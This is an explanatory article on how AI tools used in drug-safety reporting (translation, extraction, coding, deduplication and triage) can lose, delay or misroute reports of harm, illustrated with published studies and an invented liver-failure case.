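# How AI processing of drug-safety reports can hide, delay or misroute signs of harm

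## How a report of harm becomes a drug-safety signal

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines, mostly after a regulator has approved them. It relies on safety reports (formally individual case safety reports, or ICSRs), each of which describes one patient who took a medicine and then had a suspected adverse event. An adverse event is any harmful or unwanted medical occurrence after a medicine is taken, whether or not the medicine caused it. Regulators and drug companies collect millions of these reports and search them for signals. A signal is information that suggests a new causal link between a medicine and an adverse event, or a new aspect of a known one, and that merits investigation. Much of the work between receiving a report and recognising a signal is clerical: reading, translating, coding and sorting reports, and removing duplicates.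 Regulators and companies increasingly use AI for this work.

Medicines need monitoring after approval because the trials before it are small. A typical programme enrols several thousand patients for months, and often leaves out the very old, the very ill and the pregnant. An injury that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not occur in a trial of 2,000. If half a million people take the drug, about 50 will have the injury. They will go to different hospitals, where each doctor sees one case and has no way of knowing about the rest, so reporting exists to bring the cases together.

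*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), traces the drug-safety reporting system to the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the sedative caused severe birth defects. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded in 1968 with a programme through which countries share their individual case reports.

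That programme's database, VigiBase, now takes in reports from more than 160 countries. According to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026), it held 42.4 million reports on 31 December 2025, roughly 40% of which had arrived since 2021. FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug reports, held 26.3 million on the same day. The FDA says it receives about 6 million reports a year, but that figure covers everything the agency regulates, including vaccines, medical devices, food, cosmetics and tobacco.

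### From the patient to the database

Suppose a hospital doctor admits a patient with liver failure and suspects a drug the patient started six weeks earlier. The doctor, the patient or a relative can report this to the national regulator or to the company that sells the drug. Who reports varies widely between countries. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that consumers account for 53.4% of reports in the US database, FAERS, and physicians for 25.0%, while in Japan's database physicians account for 70.5% (these shares exclude Covid-19 vaccine reports and reports with no reporter type). Reports range from a full discharge summary to a few lines in an email. A person or a program has to turn each one into a structured record with fields for the patient, the drug, the dates, the events and the outcome, plus a free-text narrative. Many fields stay empty. In FAERS, only 60.4% of reports give the patient's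 age and 53.8% the sex.

Next comes the validity check. Under ICH E2D, the guideline on which regulators and industry have agreed internationally, a report needs four things before it counts as a valid case:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- at least one suspect medicine
- at least one suspected adverse reaction

A patient counts as identifiable if the report gives an age, a sex or a set of initials. If a report lacks one of the four required items, the company should keep it and try to get the missing item, but does not have to send the regulator a case report until that item arrives. A person or program that misses the only line of an email that names the drug will therefore treat a valid case as ordinary correspondence.

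Reporters describe events in their own words, so a coder assigns each event a standard term from MedDRA, the international medical dictionary for adverse events. Reports in the four databases that Panajotovikj and Mestres compared use 24,537 different terms at the level analysts usually count. If a doctor writes that a patient turned yellow and became confused, a coder might reasonably enter jaundice, a confusional state or hepatic failure. The case is then counted under the term the coder chose.

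The next step is to judge whether the event was serious. Regulators define an event as serious if it caused death, threatened life, or led to a hospital stay, disability, a birth defect or comparable harm. By this definition, a small stroke with one night in hospital is serious, but a severe headache that passes by evening is not.

That judgement determines the reporting deadline. In the United States, section 314.80 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives a company 15 calendar days to report an event to the FDA if it is serious and unexpected (not listed on the drug's current label). Other cases go to the agency in periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. In the European Union, Article 107 of Directive 2001/83/EC allows companies 15 days for serious cases and 90 days for non-serious cases that occur in the Union. Under European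 guidance, the deadline runs from the day anyone working for the company, including a contractor, first has the four minimum elements. Doctors and patients who report to the FDA voluntarily have no deadline.

A wrong entry in the seriousness field can delay a report. If someone marks a case of liver failure in Europe as non-serious, the report can wait 90 days instead of 15, and the company's records will still show that it went out on time.

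Pharmacovigilance staff use the term "triage" for deciding whether a report is valid, how urgent it is, and which queue or team receives it. In a large company the team may depend on the product, the country, the language and the seriousness of the event, so one wrong field can send a case to people who have no reason to look at it closely.

The same case often arrives more than once, for instance from the doctor, the patient's daughter and the company, so somebody has to decide which reports describe the same patient. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase for the WHO, and the FDA have similar automated methods for doing this, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025). When Panajotovikj and Mestres ran their own matching, it reduced VigiBase from 42.4 to 39.5 million reports and the FDA's database, FAERS, from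 26.3 to 20.3 million. They caution that any such matching leaves in some duplicates and removes some genuine reports, so nobody knows how many of the 6 million reports removed from FAERS were true duplicates. Treating reports about different patients as duplicates is called a false merge, and it removes genuine cases from the count.

A report in a national database may be copied to another database. About 11.1 million reports are in both FAERS and VigiBase, more than half of the reports in FAERS after duplicates are removed. These shared reports can't independently confirm a pattern, because a coding error made before a report was copied appears in both databases. An analyst who sees the same pattern in both may wrongly count the shared reports as confirmation.

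### From the database to a decision

Once a report is in the database, drug-safety teams look at whether it and many others, taken together, point to something new. Statistical screening identifies events that turn up more often with one medicine than with the others in the database; the simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). People also read the individual cases and ask how soon the event followed the first dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and what else could have caused it.

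At the FDA, staff in two centres do this work, one for drugs and one for biologics such as vaccines and blood products. A 2007 law required them to screen the database every two weeks. Congress dropped the interval in 2016 and now requires only regular screening, according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. When staff find a potential signal, they enter it in a tracking system, and the agency publishes it in a quarterly list. A listing means that the FDA is evaluating a possible risk and has not concluded that the drug causes the event. The evaluation may find that the drug is not associated with the risk, or it may lead to a label change, a formal risk-management programme, a demand for more data, or suspension or withdrawal from the market.

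According to Akin's *FDA Creates CBER Safety Council* (2026), the FDA set up a council on 19 November 2026 to review safety signals for approved biologics. The council is separate from the offices that approve these products and reports to the head of the biologics centre, who still makes the decisions. The FDA has not yet published the council's membership or procedures.

The FDA warns users of its public dashboard that reports contain duplicates and gaps, that nobody has verified their content, and that the numbers cannot show how often an event occurs. The database does not record how many people took the drug, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* cites expert estimates that only about 10% of adverse events ever reach a reporting system, and notes that press coverage of a drug can sharply increase the number of reports without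 any change in the harm. Because so few events are reported, each report lost during processing removes a larger share of the evidence available to reviewers.

### Where AI is in use now

The largest recent change came on 11 March 2026, when the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA expects the change to save about $120 million over five years. Reports now appear on a public dashboard in near real time, whereas FAERS published them quarterly.

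It is not entirely clear how much of the data has moved to AEMS. Data on drugs, biologics, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food moved first, and the drug data, which matter most here, moved on launch day. The FDA promised to add devices, human food, dietary supplements and tobacco products by the end of May, but *Adverse Events Centralized*, a commentary published that month by the law firm Morgan Lewis, still listed the device data as pending. Since then, the FDA has written on one web page that it "is implementing" AEMS and on another that it has implemented it. Neither page lists the products already transferred. Companies' reporting duties have not changed, and the FDA still directs doctors and patients to its older reporting channels.

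The FDA confirms that AEMS uses "AI-based redaction and digitization tools" but says little more. ThinkTrends, the contractor that supplies the document software, says in a press release that its platform takes in emailed forms, scanned PDFs and handwritten reports, extracts the safety data, and then classifies and codes the reports into structured records. If that is accurate, software now does intake and coding, at least in first draft, for part of the FDA's incoming mail. The FDA's wording is consistent with this account but does not confirm it, since "digitization" could mean anything from character recognition to full coding, and the agency mentions neither handwriting nor ThinkTrends. The company published no error rates with the announcement and did not describe what a human checks before a record enters the database.

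*FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, said it was unclear how the FDA would assess reports for credibility while publishing them in real time. Morgan Lewis warned its corporate clients that the FDA's new methods of turning submitted reports into database entries might affect what the database shows. This would also complicate comparisons between this year's counts and last year's, because a rise or fall in some event could come from a change among patients or from the new software.

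Duplicate detection is better documented, though the documents are older. The 2024 inventory of AI uses from the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024), lists an FDA algorithm for finding duplicates in FAERS and gives its stage as "Implementation and Assessment". The detailed entry, HHS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, describes an algorithm that covers all historical and incoming reports and uses both structured fields and free text. The entry has no implementation date and predates AEMS, so it is good evidence that the FDA built the tool and was trying it out, but weaker evidence of what the FDA uses today.

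In that entry, the department answered "Neither" when asked whether the use affects people's rights or safety, and it filed the algorithm under internal agency support. But the tool's purpose is to take reports out of the count on which safety screening depends, and a false merge can remove a real case, although the answer is understandable for a tool that tidies data before analysis. HHS's *Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) to Support Analysis of adverse event reports* records the same answer for InfoViP, a tool then in development that extracts details from narratives for FDA reviewers and sorts reports by the quality of their information. A reviewer short of time will presumably start with the reports that such a tool rates as good.

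AI's role extends beyond the first half of the chain and beyond the FDA's drug centre. CIOMS discusses use cases that include extracting case data with large language models, translating, detecting duplicates, assessing causality and dismissing false-positive signals. The FDA's food programme intends to use AI to detect signals in adverse event reports, to inform its scientists rather than replace them, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026); it has given no date. How fast any of this will happen is hard to predict. In July 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover at the top of the agency had put the pace of its AI plans in doubt.

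FDA documents on the subject may say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to change the term. The FDA (2026) adopted the change for new public documents from 16 November and is updating older ones as it revises them. The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the new name covers the same technology and does not indicate how capable it is.

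### Suppression, delay and misrouting

An error anywhere along this chain can do three kinds of harm. They need different remedies.

Suppression means a report is never counted. This happens when a valid case fails the validity check and nobody follows it up, or when it is wrongly merged into another patient's record. It is the hardest of the three to notice because it leaves no overdue item in anyone's queue.

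A report is delayed when it is counted late, because it sits in a backlog or is handled under the longer deadline for non-serious cases. The information isn't lost, but patients keep taking the drug in the meantime.

Misrouting means that the wrong people see the report. A liver failure coded as fatigue reaches the database on time but is added to a count that no liver specialist is watching. A case filed as a product complaint goes to a quality team that checks the tablets and closes the file. Misrouting often leads to delay or suppression, but it should be treated separately because every step looks complete, so a check on backlogs and deadlines will not find it. AEMS may make misrouting more likely, since the FDA also plans to use the platform for consumer complaints, reports of regulatory misconduct and whistleblower submissions, which creates more places to send a document by mistake.

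Reports of harm are suppressed and delayed on a large scale even without AI. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) summarises a study in *The BMJ* by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues of medical-device summary reports, in which a manufacturer bundles many events into one filing. The researchers found 6,308 of these reports between July 2019 and June 2025, covering 159,503 adverse events. On 694 of them, the manufacturer wrongly answered "no" when asked whether the filing was a summary report, and on 423 it entered "1" as the number of events. As a result, 11,902 adverse events went uncounted. Manufacturers filed 55% of the summary reports after the FDA's 30-day deadline.

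Those are mistakes on forms about devices, not drugs, and they don't show how often AI errs. They do provide a baseline, because an AI system should be compared with a human process that already loses and delays many reports. An AI system could well do better on average, but the pattern of errors changes. Clerks make many different mistakes, whereas a single model used for every incoming report can repeat the same mistake each time a certain phrase, language or document layout comes up, so the cases it loses may all be of one kind.

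### An invented case: eight reports of liver failure

A hypothetical new drug has been on the market for some months and has 400 safety reports. Most describe nausea, headaches and rashes, but eight describe liver failure. Liver failure is serious, and it is unexpected because the drug's label does not mention it, so a company that receives one of these eight reports has 15 days to send it on. The eight come from different hospitals and patients and are worded differently, and no doctor involved knows of more than one.

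Suppose the drug is the cause. Eight cases of a rare and often fatal condition should prompt an expert to review the file quickly, but the pipeline mishandles four of them.

One report receives the wrong MedDRA term. It is stored under the right drug but as a different event, so a search for liver failure does not return it. Two more go into a low-priority queue, where they wait behind reports of nausea and rashes. The duplicate check mistakes a fourth report for a duplicate of another patient's case and wrongly merges the two.

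Human staff make the same kinds of error, and none requires bad intent or a major malfunction. Each of the four reports has a status in the system that looks normal at a glance. A safety reviewer who searches the drug's file that month for cases of liver failure finds four.

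## Reading the report: extraction, translation and coding errors

In the invented case, one report of liver failure ends up in the database as a different event. The mistake happens while software turns a doctor's account into a structured record. The software recognises the text in a scan, translates it, extracts the details into fields and assigns standard codes. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake looks the same as something the doctor wrote.

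At any step the software can omit something the doctor wrote, invent something the doctor didn't write (often called a hallucination), or substitute one thing for another. Suppose a Portuguese hospital faxes the company a form about a 62-year-old woman who started the drug at 5 mg on 3 March. On 14 April she became jaundiced and confused, and the hospital admitted her with liver failure. She has no history of hepatitis and had also taken an antibiotic. Someone has added by hand in the margin that she is waiting for a transplant.

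### Text recognition

Software that converts the image to text might skip the handwritten note, read a fold in the paper as a tick in the "recovered" box, or change 3 March to 8 March.

A careful reader may notice the false tick, because a patient admitted with liver failure has rarely recovered by the time the form goes out. The wrong date is harder to spot. A simple rule can reject a start date that falls after the reaction, but 8 March is as plausible as 3 March. The skipped note is missing from the text that later steps receive, so finding it requires opening the original scan.

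### Translation

Translation software might drop the word "no" from "no history of hepatitis", which would suggest another cause for the liver failure. It might add that the patient recovered, or translate "liver failure" as "liver disorder". The English would still read naturally after any of these errors. A reviewer who has only the English text might question an unexpected recovery, but has no reason to question a history of hepatitis.

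CIOMS describes a drug company where translation accounted for about half the effort of processing foreign-language reports. In 2021 the company and its contractor launched an AI translation assistant for Portuguese, which cut translation effort for that language by about 30%. They then added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. A human translator checks every output, and the developers use the corrections to retrain the model at set intervals. Fewer than 10% of outputs now need correcting, and the team is considering checking only a sample.

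This evidence comes from a system in daily use, which is rare in this field. But the 10% figure counts only the translations that a person changed, so if the checker overlooks a dropped "no", that translation counts as correct. CIOMS writes that the full check would detect any failure immediately, which assumes that translators stay alert through the nine outputs in ten that need no change. In this arrangement, only the local team that received the report keeps the source document, so other teams cannot check the translation against it themselves.

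The team monitors quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a machine translation resembles reference translations. The team treated 0.6 as the level of a human translator, and the assistant reached that within six months. BLEU is useful for tracking a system over time, but it gives no extra weight to clinically important words, so deleting "no" from a 200-word narrative hardly changes the score.

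*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024), a laboratory study, shows how far such a score can diverge from expert judgement. The researchers tested a language model on reports from the safety database of GSK, the drug company that funded the work. The model had to turn Japanese reports, which mixed free text with coded fields, into English narratives for safety staff. The study is a preprint, and a later version appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports*.

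The researchers trained three open models on 131,037 past reports in four languages, each paired with a contractor's English translation. Of these reports, 58,855 were Japanese. Only mt5-xl became good enough to use. The researchers then chose 210 Japanese cases, giving priority to serious ones. Bilingual experts checked the contractor's translations of these cases to establish a reliable English version. Two other experts independently compared each model translation with that version, and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

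The model's BLEU score was 0.39, which the preprint describes as relatively high quality. The experts judged 73 of the 210 translations, or 35%, to be clinically accurate.

| Error in the model's English narrative | Cases out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Adverse event wrong or missing, or outcome wrong | 149 (71%) |
| Wrong date or time | 135 (64%) |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 127 (60%) |
| Contradictions within the narrative | 86 (41%) |
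| Wrong interval between drug and event | 48 (23%) |
| Wrong dose | 34 (16%) |

The preprint's text gives somewhat lower figures for some of these categories, such as 66% for adverse events. The first row also combines missing events with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often an event was missing. Separate ratings give a rough idea of how omissions compare with additions. The experts rated 61% of the translations as less than fully complete, and 49% contained at least a little safety-related information that was not in the source.

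These rates are weak evidence about the models available now. The models in the study had at most 7 billion parameters, and the team chose them partly because they could run on its own servers. The human baseline was also poor. The bilingual experts found nothing missing or added in only 29 of the contractor's 210 translations, and the model had learned from translations of that kind. A more lasting lesson is the risk of relying on a small pilot. In the team's pilot, an expert found 16 of 20 translations acceptable overall. The larger review used a different and probably stricter standard, but a company that had stopped after the pilot would have had a much more favorable view of the translations.

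### Automatic checks on the translation

Hakim and colleagues expected errors and built three guardrails, which are automatic checks around the model. They borrowed the idea of a "never event" from hospital safety, where it means a serious error that proper precautions should always prevent, such as giving a patient a drug despite a known severe allergy to it. Their main example in drug safety is a drug name that the model made up.

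Before the model translates an incoming document, the first guardrail converts it into a list of numbers that represents its content and measures how far that list is from those of known safety reports. A document far from all of them is probably not a safety report, and the system can flag or discard it. The researchers tested this on real reports and 25 other texts, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The guardrail achieved an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that when a real report and an irrelevant text are picked at random, the irrelevant text is farther from the known reports about 80% of the time.

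At that level of accuracy, discarding documents automatically would be dangerous. The guardrail measures how unusual a document is, and a genuine report can be unusual because it comes from a new source or describes something nobody has reported before. If the system discarded such a report, nobody would read it, while flagging it would at worst cause a delay.

The second guardrail, MISMATCH, searches the Japanese source and the English translation for drug names, using GSK's drug dictionary, and for adverse events, using MedDRA. If a term appears in only one of the texts, the system takes the case out of normal processing so that a person or another program can resolve the difference. In a random sample of 20 cases, MISMATCH caught every drug name that the experts had marked as invented.

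With only twenty cases, a perfect result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, even if each case had contained one invented name. The sample size matters less than usual here, though, because the check follows a fixed rule and one can work out where it fails. It doesn't recognise misspelled names, so if the model spells a drug correctly in one sentence and wrongly in another, the correct mention satisfies the rule and the misspelling goes undetected. Comparing names also can't show whether the model has attributed a reaction to the antibiotic when the doctor attributed it to the new drug, since both names appear in both texts.

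For adverse events, the check could in principle find omissions, such as when "liver failure" appears in the source but not in the translation. But it produced many mismatches even on the contractor's translations. The researchers suggest this is because adverse event names contain more ordinary words than drug names do. A company that sent every mismatch to a person would delay many sound reports, and staff might get used to dismissing the alerts.

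The third guardrail highlights words about which the model was uncertain. At each point in a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The guardrail calculates the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is close to zero when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token, and high when it spreads the probability over many. The system shades the tokens with the highest entropy so a reviewer can look at them first.

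Translations that the experts judged clinically accurate tended to have higher average entropy than inaccurate ones, so the model was on average more confident when it was wrong. The researchers call this counterintuitive and say it needs further study. A reviewer who trusted the shading could spend time on the better translations and skim the worse ones. Even with better calibration, the shading could not flag an omitted event, because the method can only shade words that are in the translation.

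Hakim and colleagues present the guardrails as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the guardrails do not solve misspellings and do not yet cover other never events, including errors about adverse events and about whether a reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug. The evidence supports using a check like MISMATCH for invented drug names, but it gives much less support to the claim in the preprint's abstract that such guardrails can ensure safe use in high-risk work.

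### Extraction, and the event that is not there

The software then extracts the patient, drug, events and dates from the English text. It might record jaundice and confusion but leave out liver failure. It might add a date on which the patient stopped the drug, although the doctor gave none, or enter the antibiotic as the suspect medicine.

A reviewer can catch the invented date by looking for it in the letter. The wrong suspect medicine is harder to catch because both drugs are in the letter, but the reviewer will see the mistake by rereading the relevant sentence. The missing event has no entry to check, so the reviewer has to reread the whole letter and compare it with the whole record, which is most of the work the software was meant to save.

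A blank field is much easier to catch than a missing adverse event. If the record has no suspect drug, it fails the validity check and somebody looks into it. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* recommends pairing language models with such checks, including lists of permitted terms and tests for the required record structure. These catch malformed dates and empty compulsory fields. But the list of adverse events has no fixed length. A record with two events is as valid as one with three, so no rule about structure can show that the third is missing.

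Fluent writing makes missing information harder to notice. An unsure clerk might leave a question mark or an unfinished line, but a language model usually produces a tidy record even when it has missed something. *Confident but unsupported*, which examines how language models assess liver injury caused by drugs, warns that fluent answers can look decisive when the evidence is weak, and that a model may treat an absence of evidence as reassurance. A safety reviewer can likewise take a fluent case summary that does not mention liver failure as a sign that none occurred.

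CIOMS describes a company's trial of OpenAI's GPT-4 for extraction. Earlier software, which looked for predefined types of information such as countries and event names, had not consistently improved the work. In the trial, a program first standardised the source documents. GPT-4 then filled in a template that specified which details to extract and where to look, and another program matched the answers to permitted values. Experienced staff processed cases either by hand or with the fields already filled in.

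The model's answers matched the correct values in 85–100% of fields for reports from clinical studies and 60–100% for those from patient support programmes, which companies run for people taking their drugs. The range for cases from the medical literature was 67–100%, but there were too few such cases for a reliable estimate. Staff worked an estimated 39% faster, saving about 20 minutes per case. The model extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, of which 2.4 needed manual correction.

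That is a correction rate of about 3.5%, but CIOMS does not say which data points were wrong and gives no separate result for adverse events. Losing one event in a record of about 69 data points lowers the match score by less than 1.5 percentage points, the same as getting a telephone number wrong. The correction count also excludes errors that staff missed. The system highlighted the extracted terms in the source document, which helps reviewers confirm what the model found but probably draws their attention away from sentences with events it did not extract.

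Recall, the share of events in the source that the software finds, is the figure that matters here. It is much harder to measure than precision, the share of the software's findings that are correct. A researcher can measure precision by checking only what the software produced, but measuring recall also requires looking for events in text where the software found none.

*Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* shows how hard it is to measure what a model misses. The researchers used a language model to find statements that a patient had stopped a drug, and the reason. They checked 100 extracted cases each for diabetes drugs and statins, and found a precision of 93% and 98%. To look for omissions, they read another 100 documents per group in which the model had found no reason. Under their strict definition they found no omissions, so they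 could not calculate recall. Under a looser one they found one omission for diabetes drugs and two for statins, which gave estimated recalls of 91% and 82%. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 65% to 100% for diabetes drugs and from 57% to 97% for statins, so the model could have missed almost nothing or more than a third.

Language models have had mixed results in finding adverse events in hospital notes. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review, describes tests at two US centres in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o searched notes for harmful immune reactions to cancer treatment. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.56–0.59 out of 1. It rose to 0.61–0.66 when the researchers grouped reactions by organ, so in some errors the models had identified the right organ but the wrong reaction. In another comparison in the review,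 a language model had a recall of about 95%, but only about 15% of its alerts were correct.

These figures are a poor guide to how today's systems perform in pharmacovigilance, because the models are no longer current and were tested on hospital notes rather than safety reports. But they show that a system can achieve high recall by raising many false alarms. A company that introduces AI to save staff time has an incentive to tune its system to raise fewer false alarms, even if recall falls.

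Even a recall of 95% can be too low when a signal rests on a few cases. If eight reports describe liver failure and the software misses each event independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that it finds all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. It therefore has about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one case at this step alone.

The misses may not be independent, however, and a model that repeats one mistake may miss several of the eight or none. Running it a second time is a weak check on this. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) used the model DeepSeek-V3 to extract adverse events, with the model's "temperature" set to zero so that it would always choose the most probable next token. This makes the output reproducible, including any omissions.

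### Coding the drug and the event

Extracted words must then be converted to standard terms. This is difficult for drug names because the same drug can be written in different ways. *RxNorm for drug name normalization*, whose title refers to a standard US list of drug names, examined opioid names in reports to the FDA. The standard name, "Methadone hydrochloride", appeared 1,261 times, the same name followed by a full stop appeared 2,117 times, and "Methadone hcl" appeared 11,040 times. A program that counted only exact matches for the standard name would miss most of the methadone reports.

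Software can group these name variants. *Cross-national pharmacovigilance of drug-induced intestinal obstruction*, which compares US and Japanese reports, used a program to do this because relying on unprocessed names carries a high risk of missing signals. The program's reported accuracy was up to about 97%. The remaining errors can leave a report out of the new drug's total or add another drug's report to it.

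The wording of adverse events varies too. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*, which describes the FDA's work on trial data, lists "L hip pain", "painful right hip" and "hip pain w walking" as examples that all receive the same MedDRA term. According to *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population*, version 26.1 of the dictionary groups 87,592 detailed terms under 26,180 "preferred terms", which split medical problems into separate terms for symptoms, diagnoses and test results.

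Simple text matching finds MedDRA terms for only some event names. *CTG-DB* (2026), which reorganises data from the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, compared the registry's event names with MedDRA. Only 18.41% of the distinct names matched exactly, and allowing for small spelling differences raised the total to 59.22%. About two in five names still had no match. These names come from registry entries, not safety reports, and the percentages count rare names the same as common ones, which matter more.

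Approximate matching can also substitute one term for another. "Hypoglycaemia" means too little sugar in the blood and "hyperglycaemia" means too much. But ten of the 12 pairs of adjacent letters in the first word also occur in the second, so a misspelling such as "hypglycaemia" is close to both.

A language model can use the rest of the letter to work out which the doctor meant, but it also makes errors. It may code only one of two events in the same sentence, or add hepatitis because the doctor mentioned jaundice. Perhaps more often, it picks a neighbouring term. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) tested language models on general clinical codes and found that near misses typically belonged to the same family as the right code. The paper concludes that scores which give credit for near misses are more informative. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model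 understands a medical note, but drug-safety analysts count reports term by term, so partial credit would hide errors that remove a case from the count.

### The first loss: "liver failure" becomes a raised liver enzyme

Suppose the Portuguese form passes through the earlier steps without errors. The doctor wrote "liver failure" and, a few lines down, that the patient's liver enzymes were 40 times the normal level. The software assigns the MedDRA term for a raised liver enzyme and no other liver term.

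Liver failure is much more serious than raised liver enzymes. Damaged liver cells release enzymes into the blood, and a mild rise is common and often harmless. In liver failure, the organ can no longer function, which is often fatal. But the enzymes were raised, so a checker who asks only whether the letter supports the code will find that it does. To notice the error, the checker has to ask whether the letter also describes something more serious.

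The report stays under the right drug, so the total remains 400, and comparing reports received with reports stored shows no gap. The count for liver failure falls from eight to seven, which lowers the drug's PRR for that event. The milder term may also make the case look less urgent.

Counting reports at a broader level of MedDRA does not recover the missed report, because the dictionary places liver failure under disorders of the liver and bile ducts and a raised enzyme under investigations, and the two branches do not meet higher up. A reviewer needs a search that combines terms from both. The FDA's Office of New Drugs has built standard groupings of related terms for reviewing trial data before approval, and a safety team can group terms the same way in its own database.

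A broader search also returns every patient with a slightly abnormal blood test. If 30 of the drug's reports are coded with the enzyme term, someone has to read all 30 narratives to find the one that describes liver failure. That narrative still contains the doctor's description, provided that the translation kept it.

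## Deciding urgency and destination: triage and routing errors

Even an accurately coded record can wait a long time before anyone reads it. In the invented case, two of the eight reports of liver failure sit in a low-priority queue behind reports of nausea and rashes. Software extracted and coded both liver failure reports correctly, but the mistake came in triage.

### From a score to a queue

A triage classifier scores each report, usually from 0 to 1, on a question such as whether the event is serious. Reports that score above a threshold the organisation has chosen get the label "serious", and a written rule ties that label to a queue and a deadline. If the threshold is 0.30, reports scoring 0.29 and 0.01 both get the label "not serious", and a person who sees only the label can't tell which one nearly reached the threshold.

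Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, describe the decisions a company has to make about each report: whether it is valid, whether the event is serious, whether the drug's label already lists the event and, for some reports, such as those from studies, whether the drug is likely to have caused it. The answers help determine which team receives the report.

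Software checks whether an event is on the label by comparing codes, so a coding error can produce the wrong answer. Suppose the new drug's label lists raised liver enzymes, as many labels do. The Portuguese report of liver failure, which the software coded as a raised enzyme, would then count as an expected event. Even if someone marks it as serious, the company may leave it for the next periodic report to the FDA instead of sending it within 15 days.

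Causality assessment is the least standardised of these decisions. According to *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, the plan for a review of the field, assessors mostly use clinical judgement, alone or with a standard scale. A model trained on their past decisions learns that judgement, including its inconsistencies.

### What the threshold costs

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 reports, of which 5,000 need urgent review. Its classifier flags 98% of the urgent reports (sensitivity, or recall) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (specificity).

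The classifier flags 14,400 reports, of which 4,900 are urgent and 9,500 are not. About 34% of the flagged reports are urgent, compared with 5% of all incoming reports, so reviewers reach the urgent ones much sooner. The remaining 85,600 reports, including 100 urgent ones, go into a low-priority pile.

Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. The middle row below shows the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same classifier.

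| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reports flagged | Urgent share of flagged reports | Urgent reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 97% | 7,350 | 61% | 500 |
| Middle | 98% | 90% | 14,400 | 34% | 100 |
| Low | 99.5% | 75% | 28,725 | 17% | 25 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 400 more urgent reports, and reviewers read about 18 extra reports for each one found. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds only 75 more, and reviewers read 191 extra reports for each. At some point an agency will reasonably decide that its reviewers' time is better spent on other work.

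Reviewers see the 9,500 false alarms in their daily work and will complain about them, but nobody will notice the 100 missed reports unless someone samples the low-priority pile, where about one report in 856 is urgent. An agency that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it.

Workload can also change the threshold directly. Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization*, suggest adjusting the threshold to the number of incoming reports, so that when volume rises and staffing doesn't, people review only the reports with very high scores. Under this rule, a report of liver failure might get a prompt review in a quiet month but not in a busy one.

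The two liver-failure reports from the invented case are among the 100. Suppose the threshold is 0.30. One report, a terse hospital note, scores 0.27, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught it. The other, an email from a patient's daughter saying that her mother's "liver has given up", scores 0.04. If the threshold were low enough to catch that email, reviewers would have to read most of the pile.

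### How well tested classifiers do

A sensitivity of 98% is high by the standards of published triage models. Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues (2023), in *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, tested a classifier at the Swedish Medical Products Agency. The agency assesses serious reports first, so a serious event that the reporter failed to mark as serious has to wait. The researchers trained and validated a Swedish language model on 14,985 reports to judge seriousness from the narrative and event terms alone, then froze it and tested it on 3,443 reports from the first half of 2021.

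The model recognised 65.8% of the 1,170 serious reports, missing about 400, and had a specificity of 91.3%. People also found the task hard. On a separate set of 200 reports, 93 of them serious, the model missed 32 serious reports and two experienced assessors missed 24 and 21. Some of these misses are probably errors in the reference labels, because the agency never downgrades an event that the reporter called serious, even if nothing in the text supports it.

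The harm from missed reports depends on how the agency uses the model. Bergman and colleagues propose using it to find reports that deserve a higher priority than the reporter gave them. A false alarm then takes some reading time, and a missed report keeps the priority the reporter gave it. If the agency also let the model lower a report's priority, the same error rate would delay reports that reporters had prioritized correctly.

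The model's scores would be of limited help in finding its mistakes. The Swedish models built on BERT, a type of pre-trained language model, gave scores closer to 0 and 1 than the simpler models did, including when they were wrong. Sending only reports with intermediate scores to a person would miss many of those errors.

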